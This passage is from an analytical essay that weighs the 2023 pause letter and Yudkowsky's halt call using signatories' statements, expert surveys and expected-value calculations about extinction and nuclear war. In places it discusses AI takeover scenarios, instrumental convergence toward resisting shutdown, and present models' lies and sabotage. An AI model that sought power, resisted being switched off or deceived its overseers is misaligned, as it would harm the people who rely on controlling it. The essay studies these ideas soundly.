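For a course at MIT in spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec collected the best evidence about what signatories believed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with publicly available addresses and then, to raise the response rate, nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories and offered two online forms to people who had no time for an interview.

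They admitted that the sample was very small and biased. Only people who had signed could take part, about three-quarters of the emails produced nothing, and MIT was overrepresented. The institute had also personally approached many early signatories because of their expertise, so their views may not match those of the tens of thousands who signed after publication. The contributors still came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

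Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. A large majority also did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one anonymous contributor put it. Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line" and that "doomsday is not upon us". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the institute had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Another contributor had not read the whole letter.

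They had other reasons for signing. Some wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to get the public's attention or push regulators to act. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast. Most worried about problems that had already begun or seemed close, such as misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the poor treatment of workers who label training data. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about weapons, and thought it "a sure thing" that many countries would adapt the models for war.

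A few contributors put extinction first, including James Koppel, a software researcher who would give up powerful AI over even a 1 per cent chance of it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, took a position in between. Engineers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but he thought AI might follow a path on which "you only have one shot at getting something right". He thought the stakes were higher because a mistake might be irreversible, and this argument does not require a mistake to be likely.

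The study's finding about the apocalypse is good evidence that few of the contributors considered catastrophe the likely outcome, but it does not show how many thought the chance negligible. On the forms, contributors rated statements from 1 to 5, such as that a moratorium was necessary, or that unintentionally misaligned AI was a greater concern than AI that people apply maliciously. No item measured how probable they thought a catastrophe was. Someone who puts the probability at 5 per cent could truthfully say that they do not envisage a catastrophe, yet their estimate is fifty times what the invented figures in the table require.

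### Whether a text with many signatories can have one credence

The Future of Life Institute's staff conceded in their FAQs that not all signatories agreed with them "a hundred percent". Some signed for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Aaronson described a friend in academic AI, long sceptical of doom scenarios, who signed because researchers had started writing safety papers about ChatGPT and, a few months later, OpenAI made the work obsolete with GPT-4. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into conferences. O'Callahan, who had said this was not one of his motives, told Aaronson the remark was beneath him.

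A signatory could doubt that avoiding extinction deserved priority. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) listed the philosopher Seth Lazar among the early signatories. Two months later, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

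One way to assign the letter a probability of catastrophe would be to average its signatories' estimates. Suppose three signatories think catastrophe is 0.1, 5 and 60 per cent likely. Their average is about 22 per cent, which none of them believes, and it would fall to about 3 per cent if the most worried one withdrew.

Averaging also hides why people agreed. Suppose one signatory thinks only propaganda justifies a pause, another only job loss, and a third only catastrophe. All three support the pause, but each reason would lose a vote two to one. Philosophers call this kind of result a discursive dilemma.

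Another way to assign the pause letter a probability is to use the weakest claim that every signatory accepted. That is roughly the claim that AI "can" pose profound risks, which is compatible with any probability above zero. The institute's staff wrote the text, so their probability estimate would be a more natural choice, but they did not include a number.

Signing even a short statement about a single harm did not show how likely each signatory thought that harm was. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed it, soon explained that he did not think AI posed that risk in the near future. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

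### Numbers from prominent signatories

Several prominent signatories later gave their own probability estimates in public. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes many of their statements. The two have an interest in showing that experts are alarmed, so the selection probably leans towards high figures. Telangana Today's *50 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity* (2023) reported the estimate of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, which VIVA traced to an interview with the Swedish broadcaster SVT. Duffy and Maruf's *Elon Musk warns AI could cause 'civilization destruction'* and The Hill's *Musk* (2023) cover Musk's early remarks, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives a later figure of his.

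| Signatory | Date | Likelihood | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | April 2023 | "Non-trivial" | Destruction of civilisation |
| Elon Musk | May 2023 | "Some chance" | AI destroys humanity |
| Max Tegmark | June 2023 | 50 per cent | AI wipes out humanity |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20 per cent | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Victoria Krakovna, DeepMind | 2023 | About 20 per cent | Her own death from AI before 2100 |
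| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI | 2024 | 50 per cent | Systems more capable than humans wipe everyone out, at any time |
| Stuart Russell | 2025 | No figure | Extinction, to which he said company heads give "a significant probability" |
| Elon Musk | Reported in September 2026 | Up to 20 per cent | Human extinction |

All these statements came after the letter, so they are weak evidence of what the signatories believed when they signed. Bengio's views were changing quickly, and he wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. In his post about signing, he gave no figure but said that long-term risks "have to be weighed against the probability of their materialization" and grow more uncertain as the horizon lengthens. In June, he argued in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) that even a small probability of disaster deserved serious attention because the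 harm might be so large. His estimate of about 20 per cent came out in July.

He based his 20 per cent estimate on a 50 per cent chance that AI would match human abilities within a decade, a greater than 50 per cent chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale, and a "maybe 50 per cent" chance of holding off such attacks. Multiplying 50 per cent at all three steps gives 12.5 per cent. To get 20 per cent, the second probability would have to be 80 per cent. The estimate therefore includes deliberate attacks by people as well as loss of control, and depends heavily on the second probability, for which he gave only a minimum.

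Estimates can vary a great deal with the definition of catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in 2023 that there was a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46 per cent. Tegmark gave his 50 per cent figure alongside a comparison to the dodo and other species that people wiped out because they were cleverer, which would apply only if AI became smarter than people. Krakovna was asked about her own death and answered "off the top of my head".

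On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares object to asking for a single probability of disaster. Two people may both say 50 per cent, one because they think nothing can prevent the disaster and the other because they think people could prevent it but will not, and only the second has a reason to support a pause.

Even so, most of these figures are so high that a pause could hardly have been ruled out because the risk was too small. With the invented losses in the table, someone who thinks catastrophe is 20 per cent likely could justify a pause that removed only one two-thousandth of the risk.

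### Surveys of experts and forecasters

Prominent signatories signed because they were worried, so their views are a poor guide to those of their field. In spring 2023, the usual evidence of AI researchers' views was a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The survey had 738 respondents from two large academic conferences. Of those asked how likely advanced AI was to turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance.

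The median answer was 5 per cent and a quarter of respondents answered zero, according to notes for the podcast *Shared Hallucination*. A median of 5 per cent means that at least half answered 5 per cent or less. Another 48 per cent answered 10 per cent or more, so almost nobody can have chosen a figure between 5 and 10 per cent.

Tegmark cited this survey in a TIME article quoted by Futurism, writing that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* disputes this on the grounds that the claim comes from a question with a 4 per cent response rate, and that twice as many respondents to another question expected a good outcome as a bad one.

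The low response rate is a serious weakness, because researchers who worry about extinction may have been more willing to answer. The 48 per cent figure also concerns extremely bad outcomes generally, with extinction as an example. Either problem makes Tegmark's version too strong. The researchers' optimism about outcomes is a weaker objection, because a researcher can think a good result twice as likely as a bad one and still give extinction a 10 per cent chance.

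The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed, ran in the same year, and even its AI experts had a median estimate of 3 per cent. Most of the prominent signatories' estimates are therefore several times higher than the typical expert's in either exercise.

In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, credited to Field in the podcast notes, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from being switched off. This idea is central to the case that AI might escape control, so many of the other experts were judging the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it. The 78 per cent figure also doesn't show how likely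 the experts thought a catastrophe was, because one can be concerned about a risk of 1 per cent or of 50 per cent.

By September 2026 such numbers had reached a mass audience. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. It added that people inside a lab can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a risk that almost nobody would accept when boarding a plane.

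### Aaronson's fourth question

Aaronson did not think extreme caution about AI was absurd, and he could imagine supporting a pause, but first he put four questions to the signatories. In the fourth, he asked "How can you have it both ways?" of people who had until recently ridiculed GPT as unimpressive or a scam and now said that it might threaten human existence.

Aaronson argued that if GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, so the laboratories should scale up as fast as they can. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too smart, he argued, its former detractors should admit that. He noted that people who share Yudkowsky's outlook have an easy answer, since they find GPT-4 extremely impressive and are terrified for that reason.

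A person who thinks GPT-4 is unreliable can consistently want to delay GPT-5, even if GPT-5 would be smarter, because a better model can do more harm if people use it more. A language-model researcher who told Murray why he had not signed described the danger as "misleadingly intelligent" systems, which are good enough for people to deploy widely and in critical applications but less reliable than they seem. The expected harm is the number of uses, times the chance of an error, times the damage each error does. If a new model makes half as many errors per use and people use it four times as much, the expected harm doubles.

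This answer works for misinformation or bad medical advice. It works much less well for extinction, which presumably requires a system that is very good at something. Anyone who had called GPT a mere trick and then signed out of fear of extinction would need another answer, most obviously that they had changed their mind. Bengio said that an unexpected acceleration had changed his. He also noted that the letter concerns future systems, and that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. A signatory could be unimpressed by GPT-4 and still be alarmed by how quickly it had followed ChatGPT.

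It is unclear how many people Aaronson's question applied to. One commenter on his post was unsure how far the two groups overlapped. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that many signatories who doubted GPT's intelligence also doubted the apocalypse, and so had nothing to reconcile. Aaronson addressed such people separately. If they thought ordinary harms justified a pause, he wanted them to say that the world should also have paused printing to avert Europe's religious wars, and radio to prevent the rise of Hitler.

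### Speculative harms and present ones

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the opposite objection to the letter. They agreed with the institute that misinformation, effects on work and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but thought it had picked a speculative version of each. They set out the alternatives in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*.

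The institute had warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that spreading disinformation is harder than creating it, and that they had seen no prominent case of anyone using the available models to do so. They worried more about people trusting unreliable output. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they focused less on the prospect of total automation than on companies using artists' work without payment and on workers earning less than $2 an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. On safety, they warned that attackers might hijack an AI assistant to steal personal data, which existing models already made possible.

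This objection is partly about probability. Harms that are already happening have a probability of 1, while nobody knows the chance of extinction. A small chance of a vast loss can still have the larger expected loss, so this difference in probability does not settle which should come first. But Kapoor and Narayanan observed that pausing new development does nothing about models already in use. A pause on training would therefore barely reduce the risk of harm from GPT-4 and its predecessors, however certain or serious that harm was. A supporter would have to justify the pause by what later models might do.

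They also argued that the letter distracted people from present problems and helped the companies that sold the models by exaggerating what the models could do. Narayanan accepted on Twitter that the long-term concerns were "valid", as Techdirt reported, but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, objected to the letter even though, or partly because, the institute had cited their work. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, denied that anyone was building a "digital mind", according to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. She worried instead about language models concentrating power, reproducing oppression, and damaging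 the information ecosystem and the natural environment.

The institute replied in its FAQs that present harms were "deeply concerning", that working on them and on advanced AI were "not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported measures against present harms, including the European Union's AI Act. It also said that UNESCO had used the letter to urge governments to move faster on AI ethics. If so, the letter brought some attention to the problems its critics cared about, but the institute had an interest in saying this, and neither side offered a measurement of the letter's effect. If the letter did take effort away from present harms, that loss belongs in C, the cost of the pause, and raises the break-even reduction.

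The claim that the institute was exaggerating AI's abilities looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Axios wrote in September 2026 of "breathtaking leaps" in the models' autonomy, skill at cyberattacks, and ability to speed up AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan have continued to reject the idea that AI is an existential threat, comparing it to electricity in an essay featured by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). More capable models do not refute that view, because their argument is partly about how people and institutions control what they build.

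## How likely a catastrophe the halt call assumed

Yudkowsky wrote the halt call alone, so its assumptions are easier to identify than those of a letter with thousands of signatories. He was also far blunter than the Future of Life Institute. But he made most of his forecasts conditional, dated none of them, and gave no figures for the one trade-off he described openly, which was accepting a risk of nuclear war to stop AI.

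### Two steps to extinction

Yudkowsky wrote that "the most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like the conditions of 2023 was that everyone would die. He meant that this was more likely than not, since he also called the result obvious and wrote that he expected all life on Earth to die "shortly thereafter". The phrase alone would allow a lower probability, because an outcome with a 40 per cent chance is the most likely one if no other has more than 30.

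Yudkowsky reached this forecast in two steps. Without far better preparation, he expected people to end up with an AI that pursues something other than what they want and is indifferent to them. If humanity then has to fight a superhuman intelligence, he wrote, "the likely result" is "a total loss". Extinction requires both steps, so their probabilities multiply. If each is 70 per cent likely, the probability of extinction is 49 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of extinction, he would have to be about 95 per cent sure of each step.

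Yudkowsky argued mostly by comparison that humanity would suffer a total loss. People fighting such an AI would be like a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, or like the 11th century fighting the 21st. These comparisons make it plausible that the cleverer side wins, but they assume that the AI can turn its cleverness into physical power. He gave the example of an AI that builds artificial life by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins from them. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, called that kind of assumption unproven and unlikely. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky's view does not depend on any particular story, because something smarter than him would think of a better plan.

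Yudkowsky thought people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves if they had precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI from today's "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". So his estimate covers only AI that people build without these things.

### A forecast without a date

Yudkowsky's forecast applies only if somebody builds a superhuman AI, so the risk by a given date also depends on how likely somebody is to have built one by then. Suppose a superhuman AI would have a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. If there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody builds one within ten years, the risk over those years is 9.5 per cent. If that chance is 80 per cent, the risk is 76 per cent. Two people can therefore agree with Yudkowsky about what a superhuman AI would do but disagree about whether the world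 needs to halt training now.

The article gives no estimate of when such an AI will arrive. Yudkowsky came closest to an overall forecast in a note he added to the TIME article on 31 March 2023, where he wrote, unconditionally, "I expect that we all die". If "expect" means "think more likely than not", anyone who expects this must assign a probability above one half both to such an AI being built and to it killing everyone if it is built.

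### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis, as quoted by Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They use "superintelligence" to mean a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They are not worried about existing systems.

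The condition is much the same as in 2023, but the wording has changed from "the most likely result" to "will die". In his *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the thesis, except that he would put "probably" before "dies".

The book also supplies part of what the article left out. Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", because companies are trying to build it and stand to profit, because AI can speed up AI research, and because no law of physics forbids it. They still give no date, which matters because the thesis covers only a superintelligence that people build with roughly current techniques and understanding. If superintelligence arrives in 2090 and the science of alignment has matured by then, their prediction will have come true but the thesis will not apply. To forecast extinction from this prediction and the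 thesis, a reader must also believe that superintelligence will arrive before alignment is well enough understood.

Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not proven their thesis because they cannot settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds one. He notes that their case for the difficulty of alignment relies largely on comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, and that other comparisons are possible. He contrasts nuclear weapons, which descend from lethal explosives, with superintelligence, whose predecessors have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. He also notes that a superintelligence might face billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side. Kraus doesn't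 claim that the risk is small, and he thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### 99.5 per cent, and no number at all

Yudkowsky has given at least one figure. According to Kraus, he told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. This forecast is unconditional, so Yudkowsky would have to be at least 99.5 per cent sure that somebody will build a lethal AI while Roose is alive, and at least as sure that it will kill him.

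Taken literally, the figure also leaves only a 0.5 per cent chance that AI does not kill Roose, including the chance that he dies of something else first. Even a healthy forty-year-old has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from ordinary causes each year, which adds up to 0.5 per cent in about five years. Yudkowsky probably meant to leave ordinary deaths aside, or just meant "almost certainly". The remark is good evidence that he is extremely confident, though the exact figure is unreliable.

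Yudkowsky objects to people stating such numbers at all. A discussion titled *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records his complaint that the figure works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign" and does not help people think about the underlying facts. Another participant thought he had encouraged people to state these numbers with "Death with Dignity", his post of 1 April 2022, which described survival as unattainable and success in terms of remote log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about fighting for changes in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number.

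Log-odds are a measure of belief suited to very high or very low probabilities. The odds of survival are its probability divided by the probability of extinction, and taking the logarithm makes every doubling of the odds count as equal progress. A rise in the probability of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 50 to 67 per cent. Someone who only wants to know which of two projects helps more therefore doesn't need an absolute probability of survival.

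A government deciding whether to make a sacrifice can't treat the two doublings as equal, because one reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points and the other by 17. A measure that must reduce the risk by at least 3 points to be worthwhile would be justified only in the second case. Yudkowsky asked states to make a very large sacrifice, so a reader can't judge his request on changes in log-odds alone.

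### What the years since 2023 can show

By December 2026, people had been using systems much more capable than GPT-4 for some time, and AI had not caused human extinction. This is evidence against the view that extinction would follow soon after GPT-4. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's main claim, because that claim is about systems that exceed every human at almost every mental task, and no laboratory has announced one.

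Suppose someone in 2023 saw a 30 per cent chance that the danger begins just above GPT-4, and thought that in that case extinction by the end of 2026 was 90 per cent likely. They gave the other 70 per cent to the danger beginning only with AI smarter than any human, which they did not expect by then. If everyone is still alive at the end of 2026, they should lower the 30 per cent to about 4 per cent and raise the 70 per cent to about 96 per cent, but they need not change their view of what a superhuman AI would do.

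Yudkowsky mostly thought that the danger starts above human level. But he also wrote that it seemed "imaginable" that a laboratory would cross a critical threshold without noticing. To the extent that he expected such a threshold just beyond GPT-4, he should have become a little less worried.

Over the same years, AI has become more autonomous and better at speeding up AI research, as Axios reported in September 2026, which makes it more plausible that somebody will build such a system. Conditions will also be less like those in the forecast if people take more precautions before a superhuman AI arrives. The 2025 book includes a story about Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world, and Kraus objects that the people in it barely react: Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and no country has meaningful AI regulations.

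Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour by today's systems should do little to lower the estimate. They argue that an AI weak enough to test safely is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so methods that work on the first may fail on the second. Kraus objects that they do not clearly explain why they expect such a clean break. If there is one, their claim is very hard to test before it is too late. But if the behaviour of weak systems is a poor guide to that of dangerous ones, then lies and sabotage by present models are also weak evidence for their thesis.

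### "Some risk of nuclear exchange"

Yudkowsky came closest to stating odds when he explained how states should enforce the halt. He wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to be willing to run "some risk" of such an exchange if that was needed to reduce the risk of large training runs.

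Ranking extinction above nuclear war only compares how bad the two outcomes are, so someone who thinks AI is harmless could agree with the ranking. But whether it is worth accepting some risk of war to reduce some risk of a training run depends on the size of both risks.

Let w be the added probability of nuclear war because of the halt, and let s be the loss from that war as a share of the loss from extinction. The war risk then has an expected cost of w × s × L, where L is the loss from extinction. If r is the reduction in the probability of extinction, the expected gain is r × L. L appears on both sides and cancels, so the halt is worth its war risk only if

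r > w × s.

Suppose the halt adds 5 percentage points to the probability of nuclear war, and the war would be 0.6 times as bad as extinction. To do more good than harm, the halt then has to reduce the probability of extinction by more than 5 × 0.6 = 3 percentage points. This is a minimum, because the halt has other downsides, including the loss of the benefits AI would have brought. Unlike most calculations of this kind, this one doesn't require putting a price on human extinction.

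Yudkowsky wrote of reducing the risk of training runs, but a run would not necessarily cause extinction. Suppose that the willingness to use force makes a forbidden run 20 percentage points less likely, that one such run in four would produce a superhuman AI, and that such an AI would kill everyone with a probability of 0.9. The risk of extinction then falls by 20 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 4.5 points, which is enough. If the last probability is 0.5, the risk falls by 2.5 points, which is too little. The result can therefore depend on the probability Yudkowsky argued for, that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, but it also depends on two he left out, which are how much less likely force makes a forbidden run and how likely such a run is to produce a superhuman AI.

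### How bad a nuclear war is compared with extinction

The share of 0.6 comes from estimates of how many people would starve. Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict* reported on research published in August 2022 that combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. In the worst case, burning cities would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and cut world calorie production by as much as 90 per cent. More than 5 billion people, about 63 per cent of the world's population, would die of famine.

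That percentage may be too low, even if the model is right. The researchers found that about 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people living in the countries they covered in 2010, or 80 per cent, would have no food by the end of the second year. But the estimate may also be much too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, note that scientists disagree about the climate effects, and that a group led by Reisner predicts less soot and milder consequences. An exchange that begins with one airstrike on a data centre might also stop well short of the worst case, in which the two sides and their allies explode 4,400 weapons.

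| Deaths from the war | Share of the population | Reduction needed to offset 5 points of war risk |
|---|---|---|
| 360 million, from the explosions alone | 0.045 | 0.2 points |
| 2 billion, after a war between India and Pakistan | 0.25 | 1.3 points |
| 5 billion, after a war between the US and Russia | 0.63 | 3.1 points |
| The same war, using the 2010 population | 0.8 | 4 points |

All these shares count only people who are alive when the war begins. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* explains that, for someone who counts only the present generation, the difference between peace and the deaths of 99 per cent is by far the larger. Parfit argued that, for someone who counts all generations equally, the difference between 99 and 100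 per cent is larger, because only extinction prevents every later generation from existing.

Counting future people therefore makes a war that leaves survivors a smaller share of the loss from extinction. Let k be the number of future lives that extinction would prevent for each person alive now, and let q be the probability that the war would cost those future lives too, for example through a collapse from which nobody recovers. Then

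s = (0.6 + qk) / (1 + k).

If k is 10 and q is zero, s falls to about 0.055, and the reduction needed to offset 5 points of war risk is only 0.27 points. If k is very large, s is close to q. With a thousand future lives for each present one and a 10 per cent chance that the war ends humanity's future, s is about 0.1 and the reduction needed is 0.5 points. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they expect it to severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats, so q should not be zero.

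Yudkowsky gave some indication of how he weighed the possible outcomes three days after the article appeared, when someone on social media asked how many people were "allowed to die" to prevent superhuman AI. He answered that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population", with a sustainable food supply, because that would still leave a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the post. Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* described this as a willingness to sacrifice over eight billion lives for a future in space.

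That reading leaves out his belief that building the AI was almost certain to kill everyone. If it is certain to, a war that leaves any survivors is the lesser loss, even for someone who doesn't care about future generations. His mention of the stars suggests that he does care about future generations. But his answer is only as reasonable as his near-certainty, because at a 20 per cent risk of extinction, he would be accepting several billion certain deaths to avoid an expected 1.6 billion among people now alive.

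### Enforcing a treaty

Defenders of the article thought critics had misread this passage. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one wrote that Yudkowsky was "just talking about the enforcement mechanism for a treaty", and that treaties in general are backed by force. Yudkowsky argued similarly on 30 March that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an honest writer should openly acknowledge the force a policy requires so that others can argue that the policy is not worth it.

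The next day he corrected some misreadings, explaining that the risk of nuclear war he accepted was the risk of retaliation. If a country outside the agreement was building a data centre that might kill everyone, he thought the allies should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons, even if that country threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. He had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, and still supported the taboo against doing so.

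He conceded that attacking a state that had signed no agreement would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. A reader who commented on a copy of the TIME article thought the strike was the right decision but not a precedent, because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. The reader knew of no treaty that allows force against a state outside it that has not attacked first.

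The legal dispute does not affect the condition r > w × s, but the clarifications help show what w consists of. Roughly, w is the chance that an outsider builds a forbidden data centre, times the chance that the allies strike it, times the chance that the outsider retaliates with nuclear weapons. If these are 10, 100 and 50 per cent, w is 5 percentage points. An indefinite halt would carry this risk for as long as it lasted, so even an added risk of one in 600 a year would come to about 5 percentage points over the thirty years that Yudkowsky thought safety work might take.

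Yudkowsky argued that announcing the policy in advance would make war less likely. War could start if Russia, say, wrongly expected the allies to back down, and he blamed this kind of misunderstanding for both world wars. He added that the allies should be explicit even if they were wrong about AI. This is sensible advice about threats, but a coalition could follow it and still fight a nuclear war over a harmless data centre. That risk depends on whether the coalition is right about AI, and communicating clearly would not improve its judgement.

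His critics relied on unstated probabilities too. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that an American or Chinese airstrike on a data centre in the other country "would start a war, full stop". That treats war as certain after a strike, but leaves open how likely a strike is and whether the war would become nuclear. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025), a review of the book, said the book's enforcement plan had "a huge chance" of starting a global thermonuclear war. If a huge chance means 30 percentage points, then at a share of 0.6 the plan must reduce the risk of extinction by 18 points to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks extinction is 95 per cent likely could still accept the plan.

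UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) argued that bombing a country that broke the treaty would not be an overreaction for anyone who accepted the book's premise, and pointed out that Donald Trump had ordered the bombing of Iranian nuclear facilities that year. But neither Iran in 2025 nor Iraq in 1981 had nuclear weapons when their facilities were bombed. These strikes show that states will sometimes bomb a facility to stop a dangerous technology, but very little about how a nuclear power would respond.

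### Above 99 per cent and below 20

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum praised Yudkowsky's honesty and thought his plan made sense for someone who put the probability of doom under business as usual above 99 per cent. The commenter put it below 20 per cent, and considered the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who did the same.

The probability of doom, p, does not by itself show whether the plan is worth the added risk of war, w. If the plan removes a fraction f of p, it reduces the risk of doom by f × p, so it is worth the war risk when f × p > w × s. With w at 5 percentage points and the share s at 0.6, the plan has to remove a fraction greater than 0.03/p.

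| Probability of catastrophe without the plan | Share of that risk the plan must remove |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 300 per cent, which is impossible |

On these figures, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent should accept the plan if it removes a sixth of the risk. The commenter can consistently reject the plan at 20 per cent and accept it at 99 per cent only if w × s / f lies between 0.2 and 0.99. It would lie in that range if the plan were less effective. If the plan removed only a tenth of the risk, for example, the threshold would be 30 per cent. It could also lie in that range if the plan were much more likely to cause nuclear war. A plan that removed the whole risk would have to add more than 33 percentage points to the probability of nuclear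 war before someone at 20 per cent should refuse it.

"Absolutely insane" suggests that the plan's expected harm far exceeds its benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the plan being worth adopting at 99 per cent. Raising the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 99 per cent multiplies the benefit by about five. If the expected harm from war is ten times the benefit at 20 per cent, it is still twice the benefit at 99 per cent, and Yudkowsky should reject the plan too. For the plan to be worth adopting at 99 per cent, the harm can be at most about five times the benefit at 20 per cent, assuming the plan's effectiveness and the danger of war are the same in both cases. The commenter can avoid the conflict by putting the probability of catastrophe far below 20 per cent, or by arguing that people who think doom less likely should also expect a halt to remove a smaller fraction of that probability.

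Another forum member replied that a 15 per cent risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AI than of nuclear war. This may be right about the size of the two dangers, but the decision depends on how much the plan would change each of them. The commenter seems to have seen this, and asked in return about the missing premises: how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre (w), and how much of the AI risk the strategy would remove (f). The commenter also limited the charge of insanity to bombing data centres inside other nuclear powers, and welcomed treaties.

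Using the risk under business as usual has another problem. A critic on the same forum pointed out that great powers ready to risk war over AI could also spend trillions on alignment research and put sanctions on a country that refused to join. Most people would estimate a lower risk in that world than in the world of 2023, so escalating from sanctions to airstrikes would remove less risk. Yudkowsky's whole programme might therefore be worthwhile even if the airstrikes, its most dangerous part, were not.

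The commenter believed that most AI experts put the chance of catastrophe below 20 per cent. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. At a 10 per cent chance, the example plan has to remove 30 per cent of the risk. Another forum member warned that people who know their estimates are unusually high should be careful about acting on them, but added that Yudkowsky was only advising governments, which would also hear from other experts.

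Under a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposed lower thresholds. The reader expected nearly everyone to find the proposals "deranged" if the risk was about 1 per cent, and everyone to become "Butlerian Jihadists", after the holy war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, if it was 50 per cent or more. The example figures are consistent with both judgements. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, fewer than the 250 million expected from adding 5 points to the risk of a war that kills 5 billion. But this counts only people alive now. If extinction would also prevent ten future lives for each present one, and the war would prevent none, even someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could accept the plan if it removed more than about 27 per cent of that risk.

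### "1000x or 1,000,000x likelier"

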